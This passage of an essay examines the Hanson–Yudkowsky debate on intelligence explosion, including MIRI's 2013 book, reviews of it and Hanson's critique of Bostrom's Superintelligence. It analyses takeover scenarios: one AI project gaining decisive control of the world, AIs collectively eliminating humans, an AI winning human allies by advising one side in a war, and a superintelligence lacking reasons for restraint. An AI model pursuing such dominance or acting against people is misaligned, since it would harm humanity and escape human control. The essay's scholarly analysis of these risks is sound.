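According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson has done much better on these points. Even if the result were clear, Yudkowsky could reply that an AI that rewrites itself could move away from the design it once shared with other AIs, so its later improvements might be of no use to them.

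### What would start an explosion

Good's 1965 argument began with a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thought a much less capable machine could start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence from random mutations, without foresight, by trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far more intelligently.

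An AI might be less intelligent than a computer scientist but try many more improvements, and it might search more efficiently than natural selection. It could also use each improvement in its next search, which natural selection never could.

Yudkowsky also considered the opposite possibility, that a semi-intelligent AI would be no better at improving itself than mice are at modifying mice. People would then have to do the work until the AI could match human computer scientists. As an upper limit, he imagined an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast in many copies. If even that AI could not build something better than itself, neither could humans. His median estimate was that an explosion needs much more than an improved optimizing compiler but significantly less than this fast von Neumann. He said he based this estimate mostly on ignorance.

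Yudkowsky contrasted a low chance that any one system would set off a foom with a much higher chance over several decades. Researchers keep building systems that combine intelligence and amount of search in new ways, and so far none has set off a foom. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not yet happened. After n attempts without a foom, it puts the chance on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one in the next m attempts at m/(n + m + 1). If there had been 100 such systems, the next would have about a 1% chance, but the next hundred together would have almost 50%. Yudkowsky gave no such figures. The rule assumes that the chance is the same each time and that nobody knows anything else about it, so it cannot be used to determine whether a foom is possible at all.

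How capable an AI must be to start an intelligence explosion affects who would win. If a fairly simple program can start one, a small team might get there before anyone else notices, and the AI would then do most of the work. If the AI must first become a good computer scientist, people will spend years getting it there, while their rivals read their papers and hire their staff. The second case is much closer to Hanson's view.

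### People and policy

Yudkowsky pointed out that a global takeoff could still leave people out, because AIs might exchange improvements with one another while human brains, which have no ports for new algorithms, stayed the same. He compared people to a country that can stay poor indefinitely because its laws keep out foreign investment. Even if an AI could get improvements across that barrier, it would usually earn more by investing in another AI. This is a good reason not to assume that improvements shared widely among AIs would also be shared widely with people. But people might also gain as owners of AIs, and Hanson had included owners in the economy he expected to grow. That would depend on the AIs continuing to respect their property, which Yudkowsky did not consider in his comparison.

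The two scenarios also lead to different advice. In a local takeoff, the leading project would most need to solve what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, the problem of building an AI whose goals are good for people. In a global takeoff, even a few friendly AIs would help. If one in a million cooperating AIs were friendly, people might get a millionth of the universe, which he thought was a lot. Someone would still have to solve the problem before the takeoff, and higher returns would leave less time.

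Yudkowsky thought the outcome, one winner or many, might be close enough for policy to decide. A project with good intentions might gain enough of a lead, through money, computers or better researchers, to become the single winner in a world that would otherwise have had many. But he pointed out that such a project would probably require its AI to prove that each change to itself preserved its goals. The AI would need to be better at computer science before it could start improving itself, so a careless rival's AI could start sooner.

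### Hanson's response

Hanson responded briefly to this part of the report in 2014, when he was discussing Bostrom's book on his blog and a reader asked whether he had read the report. He replied in the comments that he had not seen it before, and that the part on local and distributed explosions made Yudkowsky's views clearer to him. He took it as confirmation that Yudkowsky expected one project to grow much faster mainly because he thought architecture was important, which Hanson doubted was as important as that. His claim not to have seen the report is hard to reconcile with the report itself, in which Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's reply to a draft. Hanson may have seen only part of the draft, or forgotten it.

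Hanson does not appear to have written a longer reply to the report. The LessWrong wiki's page on the debate lists his 2014 post on Bostrom's book among later material. He also argued against a local explosion in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director when the report came out, has quoted. Hanson compared the scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot" and referred readers to the 2013 edition of the debate, which reprints the report. His first argument was again that architecture had made only a modest difference to the performance of AI systems, this time over sixty years of research.

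Hanson's reading of the report was partly right. Yudkowsky did expect better algorithms to bring the largest gains, and in his local scenario the winner starts with an algorithm that nobody else has. But the main reason he gave for expecting a single winner was the size of the returns, which could in principle also come from speed or hardware. Hanson's comment did not address that argument, or mention that the chess programs had moved Yudkowsky towards Hanson's view.

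## MIRI's 2013 book edition of the debate

By 5 September 2013 MIRI had released *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book that collects the 2008 posts and several later pieces, with Yudkowsky's report as the last chapter. MIRI gave the book away in three e-book formats, and Amazon also sells it for a small fee, according to MIRI's web page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Muehlhauser (2013), in *MIRI's September Newsletter*, counted the book among the institute's "non-math research", along with interviews and blog analyses.

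The book has 62 chapters in four parts. The prologue has nine chapters and begins with Hanson's posts on UberTool. The main exchange has 43 chapters and the conclusion has three. The postscript contains two posts on another subject, the 2011 transcript, Hanson's posts of July 2011 and February 2013, Yudkowsky's report, and a summary of the debate by Kaj Sotala, who wrote about the risks of AI. Shulman contributed two of the chapters and Miller one.

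### Space and order

The table of contents in Hanson and Yudkowsky gives the first page of every chapter, so readers can work out how much space each contributor had. The figures for the two men include the comments they left under posts.

| Contributor | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 31 | 177 |
| Yudkowsky, without the report | 25 | 239 |
| Yudkowsky's report | 1 | 153 |
| Both, in the 2011 transcript | 1 | 62 |
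| Sotala | 1 | 57 |
| Shulman and Miller | 3 | 18 |

The 2013 book has more chapters by Hanson, a critic of MIRI, than by Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, and it opens with four of Hanson's posts in a row. It also includes the 2011 audience vote, which went against Yudkowsky, and the post in which Hanson explained why he still disagreed.

With the report, though, Yudkowsky has more than twice as many pages as Hanson, rather than about a third more. Nobody replies to it in the book. Hanson's last chapter ends on page 504, and 210 pages by Sotala and Yudkowsky follow.

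This order is mostly chronological, since Yudkowsky finished the report after Hanson had written his two posts. But MIRI placed Sotala's summary after *Foom Debate, Again*, although the summary is dated 28 January 2013, three weeks before that post. Hanson's most recent argument is therefore followed by a summary and then a report, neither of which discusses it.

Hanson probably did not leave the report unanswered on purpose. In 2014 he told a reader that he had not seen it before, although it had been the last chapter of a book with his name on the cover since September 2013. He may never have read the finished book to the end. MIRI could have asked him for a reply, and a few pages on the returns to self-improvement would have made the book more useful.

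### Editing

The editor kept the authors' comments, left out those of other readers, and ended each chapter with a link to the original page. MIRI describes its other changes as minor updates, corrections and additional citations. One of them changed a post's title from "Optimization and the Singularity", as the LessWrong wiki lists it, to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". The new title is clearer because people also used "Singularity" for a general speeding-up of the economy, which Hanson expected too.

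The book does not name its editor, and the foreword is unsigned. In a review, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström guessed that Muehlhauser was responsible. A commenter replied, "I did the editing", but said that someone else had written the foreword.

### Sotala's summary

Sotala wrote the summary at Muehlhauser's request and had a draft by November 2012, according to the wiki. He organized it by topic instead of following the order of the posts. He first sets out Yudkowsky's case in three sections, on optimization, recursive self-improvement and "hard takeoff", meaning a rapid rise to dominance. Hanson's objections come next, under the heading "Questioning Optimization Power". Later sections cover emulations, architecture and content, the trading of knowledge, and whether growth would be local.

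Sotala's summary makes the debate much easier to follow, but it changes who has to answer whom. In 2008 Hanson went first, and Yudkowsky had to answer his UberTool puzzle. Sotala reaches the puzzle after almost thirty pages and treats it as an objection to a theory the reader has just learned.

Sotala also combined arguments from 2008 and 2011, usually without saying which year they came from, and left out two concessions. On Cyc, he reports Hanson's answer that the system might not know enough yet, but not Hanson's later admission that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format, which appears some 45 pages earlier in the book. On speed, he reports Yudkowsky's argument that a takeoff would probably last less than a week, but not Yudkowsky's statement that his case would hold even if a takeoff lasted two years. The summary therefore makes the two men look further apart than they were.

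Yudkowsky called the one-week forecast an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds startling but ought not to. A 2 GHz processor can carry out about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. That gap is narrow on a scale that includes every length of time in physics. He inferred that an AI would probably need either fewer steps than a week allows or more than a century does, and that a fast AI would beat the slow ones.

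Hanson was not persuaded, and the argument does depend on how wide a range one starts with. If the number of steps could be anything from 1 to 10^40, the gap covers four powers of ten out of forty, or 10%. If there is already reason to think the number lies between 10^12 and 10^22, the gap covers 40%. Two years comes to about 10^17 steps, in the middle of the gap.

Sotala's summary also covers an argument over whether AIs would get rid of people. Yudkowsky said that even if no single AI pulled ahead, the AIs as a group might, and they could all gain by eliminating humans, who would be slow and contribute nothing. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to kill off humans while preserving those institutions. Yudkowsky thought that much human cooperation comes from a sense of honour, which AIs might lack. Hanson replied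 that honour helps people cooperate with those they meet every day, while large societies depend on institutions, so selfish AIs would need them just as much. This gives AIs a reason to keep some institutions, but they could keep courts and contracts that exclude people.

### Sotala's own analysis

Muehlhauser had asked for an analysis as well as a summary, but Sotala marked only two short passages as "Analysis". In one, he criticises Yudkowsky's account of optimization. Yudkowsky held that evolution is a cumulative search and star formation is not, because a star that burns brighter or longer has no effect on what the next star is like. Sotala wanted a more rigorous distinction. He noted that stars form gradually out of existing matter, so the present state of the universe affects which stars form later, and that this could also be called cumulative.

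The objection is sound but limited. Earlier stars also scatter heavy elements, which end up in later ones. Yudkowsky needed to distinguish replicators from stars by inheritance, since a better replicator leaves more copies of itself and a bright star does not. That distinction is easy to add, and his argument about AI doesn't depend on stars, but the passage shows how loosely he had defined his central concept. In February 2013, Hanson made the related complaint that one can describe almost any kind of growth as optimization.

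The other passage mostly supports Yudkowsky. He had argued that the less a group depends on outsiders for hardware, electricity and other supplies, the more it gains from its own discoveries. Sotala found nearly the same argument in *Engineering Utopia*, a 2008 paper by J. Storrs Hall, who expected AIs to gain from trade with people until the AIs were fast enough to trade only with one another. In Hall's version a community of AIs leaves humanity behind, which is compatible with Hanson's view that no single project would.

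Sotala then compared the argument to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a computer program runs on more processors. Suppose that a fraction f of a group's performance depends on one capability, and that the capability becomes n times better. The group's overall performance then improves by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

Sotala gave no figures, but a few values show what the formula implies.

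| Share of performance that improves (f) | Capability 10 times better | Capability 1,000 times better | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

The part that does not improve sets the limit. For a foom, the AI has to keep taking over work that outsiders used to do, so that f moves towards 100%. Yudkowsky thought that advanced nanotechnology would make this possible, because a single site could produce its own machines, computers and solar cells. He also imagined a country with a one-day lead in running emulations at a thousand times human speed. That lead would be worth nearly three years of research. (Sotala writes that such emulations could do a year's research in an hour, but an hour would give them only about six weeks.)

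Hanson replied that no law makes production increasingly local. A processing plant's output grows roughly with its volume, while its cost grows with its surface area, so cost rises as the two-thirds power of output. Doubling the output then raises the cost by about 59% and makes each unit about a fifth cheaper. Transport costs favor local production, and which effect is larger depends on the product. This is a good reason to expect roughly equal partners to keep trading. It is a weaker reason to expect trade from an AI that wants to avoid depending on anyone, since it might accept higher costs.

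### Reviews

Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, wrote about the book on the economics site Econlib (2013) at the start of September. He agreed with Hanson that if a superintelligence ever came, it would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

Caplan was doubtful because clever adults do not become cleverer over time, even when they spend their lives studying intelligence, and because self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. One of his readers answered that people cannot usefully alter their own brains but a machine with access to its source code might, and that a process can level off far above human ability. Both answers are correct, and none of Caplan's evidence comes from minds that can rewrite themselves, which Yudkowsky's argument was about.

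In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, published on 15 October, Häggström (2013) recommended the book warmly to academically able readers. He declined to say who was right, though he found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing in most places. He thought Hanson tends to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky tends to work out how things happen and deduce from that what could happen for the first time. As a statistician, he considered Hanson's few jumps in growth too small a data set, with too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. He called Sotala's summary competent and fair but did not see why the book needed it.

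Häggström also had doubts about Yudkowsky's side. One chapter, "Surprised by Brains", is a dialogue in which two observers who have never seen intelligence argue over what the first humans might do. Yudkowsky used it to show that unprecedented things do happen. Häggström enjoyed it but thought it came close to the reasoning of cranks who point out that people laughed at Galileo too.

Häggström's main challenge concerned Engelbart. He supposed that writing takes up perhaps 2% of research, so a better word processor can speed research up only a little, while the thinking inside an AI might be 90% of the work. He asked whether this was a difference in kind, since improvements to the 90% would also run out and the remaining 10% would then hold back progress. Amdahl's law supports him, because it limits the overall speedup to about 1.02 times for the word processor and ten times for the AI. Häggström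 recognized that a much better mind might then find ways to speed up the remaining 10%, but he asked why a word processor could not do the same. The best answer is probably that a 2% gain barely improves engineers' ability to solve the next problem, while a tenfold gain improves it a lot. How much this would help an AI depends on how much of the remaining work has to wait for factories and experiments, which nobody in the book estimates.

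Neither Caplan nor Häggström says the book changed his mind, but it became a standard text for checking Hanson's and Yudkowsky's claims. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites it by page.

### No joint conclusion

Häggström noticed that both men took seriously a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. It implies that two rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who each know the other's estimate of a probability, cannot go on disagreeing about it. To Hanson and Yudkowsky, their lasting disagreement was therefore a sign that at least one of them was being irrational. (Häggström doubted this, because he saw no reason why two rational people must start from the same assumptions.)

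The book contains no joint statement or revised conclusion by Hanson and Yudkowsky. The foreword only describes the contents. The only chapter under both names is the 2011 transcript, in which each man sums up for himself. The part called "Conclusion" consists of three posts from the 2008 debate, one by Hanson and two by Yudkowsky. Hanson alone wrote the chapter "We Agree: Get Froze", which is about cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. Sotala writes at the start of his last section that the two "fail to reach agreement".

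Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to writing something together in the comments on the fourth chapter. Hanson had listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, such as how easily information leaks and whether quality depends on a few large choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly", because a mind much more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it had good goals. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. Hanson was not sure he understood "recursivity", one of the factors Yudkowsky cared about most.

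## Hanson's 2014 review of Bostrom's Superintelligence

The next round of the debate began with *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom (2014) asked how long a machine would take to go from the level of an ordinary person to a level far beyond all of humanity, and whether one project could come out of that period in control of the world. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. Hanson reviewed it on Overcoming Bias on 24 July 2014, in a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom".

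### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom defined the takeoff as starting when a machine matches a typical adult who has the information and tools available in a rich country, and ending at "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond humanity's combined ability. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom separated how fast a takeoff will be from when it will start, because someone can think human-level AI is very distant and still expect a quick takeoff.

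He put the speed of a takeoff into one expression:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement per unit of effort. Bostrom described the expression as only qualitative because he had no agreed measure for any of the three quantities. Recalcitrance can also change as the system improves, much as in a jigsaw puzzle the corners and edges go in easily, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again.

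Bostrom argued in part that recalcitrance may be low around the human level. He thought it was fairly high for better diets, schools, drugs and organisations, so he expected any rapid takeoff to come from machines. For machines, he considered algorithms, content and hardware separately.

Bostrom found algorithms the hardest to judge. If one missing insight had held up human-level AI, a system might jump from well below people to well above them once someone found it. He also imagined an AI with specialised tricks and a general reasoner, which uses whichever gives the better answer. If the tricks score 50 and never improve, while the reasoner starts at 10 and gains 10 a year, the AI scores 50 for four years and then starts gaining 10 a year, with no change in the amount of work going into it. Bostrom also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that "village idiot" and "Einstein" seem far apart only to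 people, so a machine could cross the gap between them in about a month.

Bostrom's example for content was a hypothetical descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington system that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. If it could read as well as a ten-year-old but at a machine's speed, it could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Bostrom called such an unused stock of knowledge a content overhang. A hardware overhang would exist if, when the software first worked, there were already enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. He noted that a million dollars could scale up a program that runs on a PC by a factor of thousands, while scaling up one that needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive.

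That autumn, the AI researcher Katja Grace ran a weekly reading group on the book on LessWrong. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, which covered the speed of takeoff, one participant asked why a machine that reads so fast would not have read most of the Internet before reaching the human level. Its developers would presumably have bought cheap hardware earlier too. Another participant suggested that weaker machines might be unable to read at all, but admitted that this doesn't explain why the ability to read would appear suddenly. Developers later trained language models on much of the public web while the models were still poor at reasoning, which supports the objection in one respect.

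The other part of Bostrom's case concerns effort. At first, people do nearly all the work of improving a system. As it becomes promising they put in more money and more researchers, and eventually the system may do more for its own improvement than everyone outside it. Bostrom called this point the crossover:

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

Each O is the optimization power from one source, and only the effort that reaches this particular system counts. Bostrom gave two illustrations of what could follow. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system puts all its ability into improving itself, then dI/dt = I/k, where I is its intelligence and k is a constant, and it grows exponentially. In the other illustration recalcitrance falls as the system improves, in proportion to 1/I. A constant outside effort c then doubles the system's ability every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for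 hardware and software together. When the system's own effort counts as well, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I) · I

At the crossover, I equals c. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the formula goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover.

This illustration assumes that constant effort produced the historical doublings. If effort had doubled as often as results did, recalcitrance would have been constant, and the milder exponential case would apply. Intel's results grew faster than its research spending, so chips probably fall between the two cases. Bostrom stated the assumption and used the illustrations only to argue that feedback makes a takeoff faster.

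Recalcitrance could also rise. If it doubles whenever intelligence doubles, then dI/dt is constant, and even a system that does all its own research improves linearly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that progress would be even harder because of a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which people may face too. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*, quoted Bengio's comment that this could explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

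### From a lead to control of the world

Bostrom then asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. If a takeoff lasts days, a second project is very unlikely to begin its takeoff before the first has finished. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be taking off at the same time. For a moderate takeoff, he thought either outcome could easily occur.

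To estimate how far apart AI projects might be, Bostrom compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies, including the fission bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The gaps ranged from one month to sixty months. Some secrets have lasted much longer, such as China's monopoly on silk, which it kept for over two thousand years. He thought mathematical inventions might be closer to AI because they don't require factories. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

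Two projects whose takeoffs overlap can still end up far apart in ability. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The table below applies his second illustration to two projects six months apart to show how such a gap can open. It gives ability as a multiple of the level at the crossover.

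| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 times |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 8 times |
| 17.9 | 259 | 3.8 | 69 times |

Nearly all of the lead appears in the last few weeks. The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and that recalcitrance keeps falling. Hanson doubted that one project could keep such gains to itself.

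Bostrom accepted that copying holds a leader back, but compared a follower to a racing cyclist who loses the shelter of the riders ahead after dropping too far behind. The leader may have moved to a system so different that its improvements are useless on older ones. An AI also has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach, which partly answers Hanson's 2011 point about Silicon Valley. The answer is only partial because, until the crossover, people do most of the work and can still change jobs.

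A project with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom attributed such restraint to reasons such as risk aversion, the fear that a smaller group of conspirators will turn on the rest, and the cost of a war. He argued that a superintelligent AI might have none of these reasons to hold back.

### Hanson's question

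Before writing his review, Hanson read the book and a few dozen other reviews. Only two of those, both on GoodReads, mentioned the problem he had been raising since 2008. He wrote that this made him look like the one with the problem, and he asked readers to explain where he was going wrong.

Hanson still expected machines to become better than people at nearly every mental task and to speed up economic growth, though he thought software might take centuries to reach that level. He again rejected the idea of a local explosion, which he now described as a project going, in perhaps weeks, from usually losing to one person with ordinary tools to easily taking over the world.

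Hanson's key question was how one small project could innovate so much faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else is already trying as hard as they can. He did not think feedback was a sufficient explanation, because better software helps people write better software outside the project as well as inside it. If the project doubles its ability every month, and outsiders with tools almost as good double theirs every 1.05 months, then after a year the project has improved about 4,100-fold and the outsiders about 2,800-fold. Both have grown explosively, but the project's ability is only about 1.5 times that of the outsiders.

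Grace made a related point in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the reading group's session on decisive advantage. Before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. This is a good argument up to the crossover, but it applies less afterwards, when the system depends mainly on itself.

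### Modules, small gains and hardware

Hanson defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He saw the brain as a large collection of modules, each well adapted to its job, and believed most tasks needed many modules at once. This gave him a new answer to one of Yudkowsky's 2011 arguments, that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. If there are a hundred modules whose quality varies independently, and each task uses fifty of them, two random tasks share about 25 modules. Performance on them then has a correlation of about 0.5, even though no single module makes anyone generally clever.

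Hanson described software in the same way. Over seventy years, people had slowly built up libraries of modules for computers. Much of the work is making new modules that closely resemble old ones but function in slightly different circumstances, because software is fragile and general solutions are hard to find. The ability to write software itself depends on many modules. He concluded that a system much better at innovating in all areas would need much better versions of thousands of modules, far more than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

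This conclusion depends on the modules needing separate improvement. A faster computer improves all of them together, and a better general method of learning might too. Hanson responded to the second possibility by arguing that a project would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He doubted that anyone would find much useful new theory about the nature of intelligence, and again cited his own years in AI research, which had ended two decades earlier, as a reason to expect little from new architectures. A follow-up post, "Irreducible Detail", discussed how general theories usually leave many details that one cannot derive from them.

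Hanson repeated his 2011 view that most software progress depends on cheaper hardware. If he was right, a hardware overhang is unlikely, since developers would build a system as soon as computers could barely support it and would have little computing power left over for a sudden expansion. Bostrom's overhang requires the software to come after the hardware is already more than powerful enough. Hanson's premise would also make it harder for a poorly funded project to lead, but easier for one that can buy more computers than anyone else.

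Hanson's argument also relied on trade. A team that improves a software tool usually sells access to it, which funds further work and lets others build on the result. A project that hides its work denies others that benefit but gives up the revenue. Hanson did not consider a project that keeps its system secret and sells what the system produces. Such a project could earn money without giving rivals its code, although customers could still use its products in their own research.

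### Twenty doublings

Hanson gave no figures for how fast the project would have to grow, but a rough calculation illustrates his objection. If a project started with a millionth of the world's capacity, it would need about twenty doublings to match everyone else, since 2^20 is about a million. To do that in four weeks, it would have to double every 1.4 days. Hanson gave the doubling time of the world economy as fifteen years, about 3,900 times as long.

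The result depends on how much time the project has and where it starts. The table accounts for the world's growth in the meantime.

| Time taken to match the world | Starting with a millionth | Starting with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | doubles every 1.4 days, 3,900 times the world's pace | every 4.2 days, 1,300 times |
| 1 year | every 18 days, 300 times | every 54 days, 100 times |
| 5 years | every 90 days, 61 times | every 260 days, 21 times |
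| 10 years | every 180 days, 31 times | every 500 days, 11 times |

Starting ten thousand times larger reduces the required pace only by a factor of three, because each doubling adds so much. Allowing a year instead of four weeks reduces it thirteenfold. In 2008 Hanson expected the whole economy to double every week to every month after its next jump, and the project in the second row, which doubles every 18 days, falls within that range. So he could not call the pace itself absurd, and his objection has to be that one project would reach it while everyone else stayed at the old pace.

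In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a reader objected to the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The reader argued that the team might only need to beat the world's armies, or could steal wealth faster than others created it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later argued with Yudkowsky over the speed of takeoff, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest share of world output. World output was then about 80 trillion dollars a year, so the share would be roughly an eighth. Christiano added that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's.

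Christiano saw one way a tiny project could rise suddenly. If the world abruptly came to depend on a resource that had seemed minor, such as AI research, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely because investors and governments would have to fail to see the change coming.

Other participants brought up the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. The Spaniards also had help from disease and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI could find human allies too, by advising one side in a war. That would make a takeover possible without twenty doublings, but the AI would still need a large advantage over rival advisers, and Hanson disputed that it would have one.

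### The blacksmith and the copied brain

Hanson illustrated his view with a person in the year 1000 who knows only that something called industry is coming, will be powerful, and involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry, then stands in the town square waving it about and ordering everyone to bow. This is silly because industry needed thousands of inventions, sits in thousands of places and takes thousands of people to run. Hanson thought that one project likewise could not invent superintelligence.

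Hanson's comparison with a blacksmith makes his position vivid, but like his 2011 comparison with cities, it assumes the point in dispute. A blacksmith cannot copy himself, but people can copy software as often as their hardware allows, producing a workforce with a single goal. Bostrom listed this among the advantages of software. Hanson replied to the whole list that all software has these advantages, so they cannot set one project apart from the others. That is true when rivals' software is nearly as good. But if only one project has a system that can do the work of thousands of engineers, copying turns a small difference in software into a large difference in labour.

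A much later commenter on the post suggested that a system might win by asking a better question than everyone else. The commenter's examples were Ignaz Semmelweis, who cut deaths in maternity wards by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcom McLean, who built up container shipping. Both show that one idea can matter more than thousands of small ones. But neither man came close to controlling the world, and the gains from containers went to shippers everywhere, as Hanson expected.

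Hanson made one exception, for brain emulations. He found a sudden gain plausible there because a brain copy that almost works is not very useful, a point he had made at Jane Street. An emulation project would move a lot of intelligence from people to machines at once, without having to create it. He set the case aside because Bostrom thought other software would probably come first.

Bostrom had his own reasons to expect a sharp change from brain emulation. Building the first emulation might take an industrial array of brain scanners, but improving it afterwards would be a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to one region to see what happened, or find cheaper ways to simulate each cell. A single scanned brain might be enough, because different copies could train for different jobs. But he also thought that emulation would require a large project and that others would probably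 see it coming, since insect and mouse brains would be emulated first. Emulation therefore supports the case for a sudden jump more than the case for a secret one.

Hanson's distinction between moving intelligence and creating it also applies to Bostrom's content overhang. A machine that reads the whole Internet takes in knowledge that people have already produced, so the need for thousands of small inventions is a weaker objection here. Hanson could answer that every project can read the same Internet, so none gains a lead that way.

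### How well the review fits the book

Hanson wrote that much of the book was based on the premise that one software project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could take over "within a few weeks". Bostrom's conclusion was broader. He thought a fast or medium takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, and his medium range covers months and years. His chapter on speed doesn't include weeks in either range, though the next chapter counts them as fast. His example of a six-month lead runs for a year. Hanson quoted the ranges correctly and then argued against the fast end, where his objection is most convincing.

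Hanson's question still applies to the slower cases. A project that takes a year to match the world has to outgrow it by a factor of hundreds, and Bostrom offered no estimate of how it would do so. Compared with a faster takeoff, a year gives rivals more time to copy, buy or steal from the project, which supports Hanson's argument, but it also gives the project more time to raise money and acquire computers, which supports Bostrom's.

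Hanson also read too much into Bostrom's diagram of a takeoff, where the levels for one person and for humanity are flat lines. He inferred that the AI project was not sharing its innovations and that everyone else's tools were barely improving. The lines were flat only because Bostrom had fixed both levels at the abilities of 2014. That choice causes a different problem for Bostrom, because a system could pass humanity's 2014 level without being ahead of its rivals, several of which may have passed it too.

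Hanson was also imprecise about the gaps between projects. He said Bostrom expected them to resemble the "years and decades" between countries' nuclear weapons and rockets. Bostrom worked from the gaps between the leader and its nearest follower, which ranged from one month to five years. The gaps of decades were between the first country and the fourth or fifth.

Hanson's objection also depends on the size of the project. Bostrom considered projects ranging from a lone hacker to a national programme or an international collaboration, and noted that the Manhattan Project had brought together a very large fraction of the world's best physicists. A project of that size starts with much more than a millionth of the relevant capacity, which weakens Hanson's objection but also the picture of a small team overtaking the world.

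On 5 November, Hanson added a note to the review. He praised the book's analysis of the consequences of foom and the possible policy responses, but wrote that Bostrom "simply doesn't" give an argument for expecting foom. According to Hanson, Bostrom mentioned a few factors that might raise or lower the chances, and otherwise assumed that readers found foom likely enough to be worth studying.

This is wrong as a claim about speed. Bostrom spent a chapter arguing that effort would rise and that recalcitrance might fall, and he based his conclusion on that argument. Hanson was closer to right about one project pulling ahead. Bostrom did argue that an AI leaks less than a company and that a follower can fall too far behind to copy, but these arguments better explain how a project might keep a lead than how it would outproduce everyone else. The crossover doesn't explain that either, because a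 system can contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do while those outsiders, busy with other systems, still achieve far more in total.

A participant in *Superintelligence 6* reached much the same view and called the case for a faster takeoff "weak". The participant agreed that people would put more effort into a promising AI, but thought this happened to all sorts of projects without any of them coming to rival the world. They wanted numbers for how much the effort would grow and where the crossover lay, because at least one of these would have to be unusual. *Book review*, a July 2014 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, complained that Bostrom made little use of evidence about how intelligence evolved and how software improves. The reviewer traced nearly all of his disagreement with Bostrom about a single winner to the speed of takeoff.

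Brundage, then at Arizona State University, thought that *Superintelligence* was by far the best work on its subject but that it "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid takeover by one system. He cited Hanson's argument about modules and Grace's finding that there was surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between funding for a technology and its later rate of progress. That finding affects the numerator of Bostrom's fraction, since extra effort may produce less progress than he supposed. It is weaker evidence about an AI that does the research itself, because funding is not the same as research ability.

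Hanson's other follow-up, "Regulating Infinity", was about how fear of an almost unlimited power can seem to justify almost unlimited regulation. His doubts about foom therefore mattered in practice, since a government that expected one project to take over the world would have reason to restrict all of them. Much of Bostrom's book, however, is about how hard it is to give a machine goals that are safe for people. Brundage thought that work would be useful even if no single superintelligence ever came to dominate, because less powerful systems need good goals too.

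## AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and what each man has said since

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, published on Overcoming Bias by early August 2017, Hanson wrote that AI risk had become "something of an industry". He saw foom as the main reason for society to worry, yet he found almost no recent discussion of how probable it was. He still thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did.

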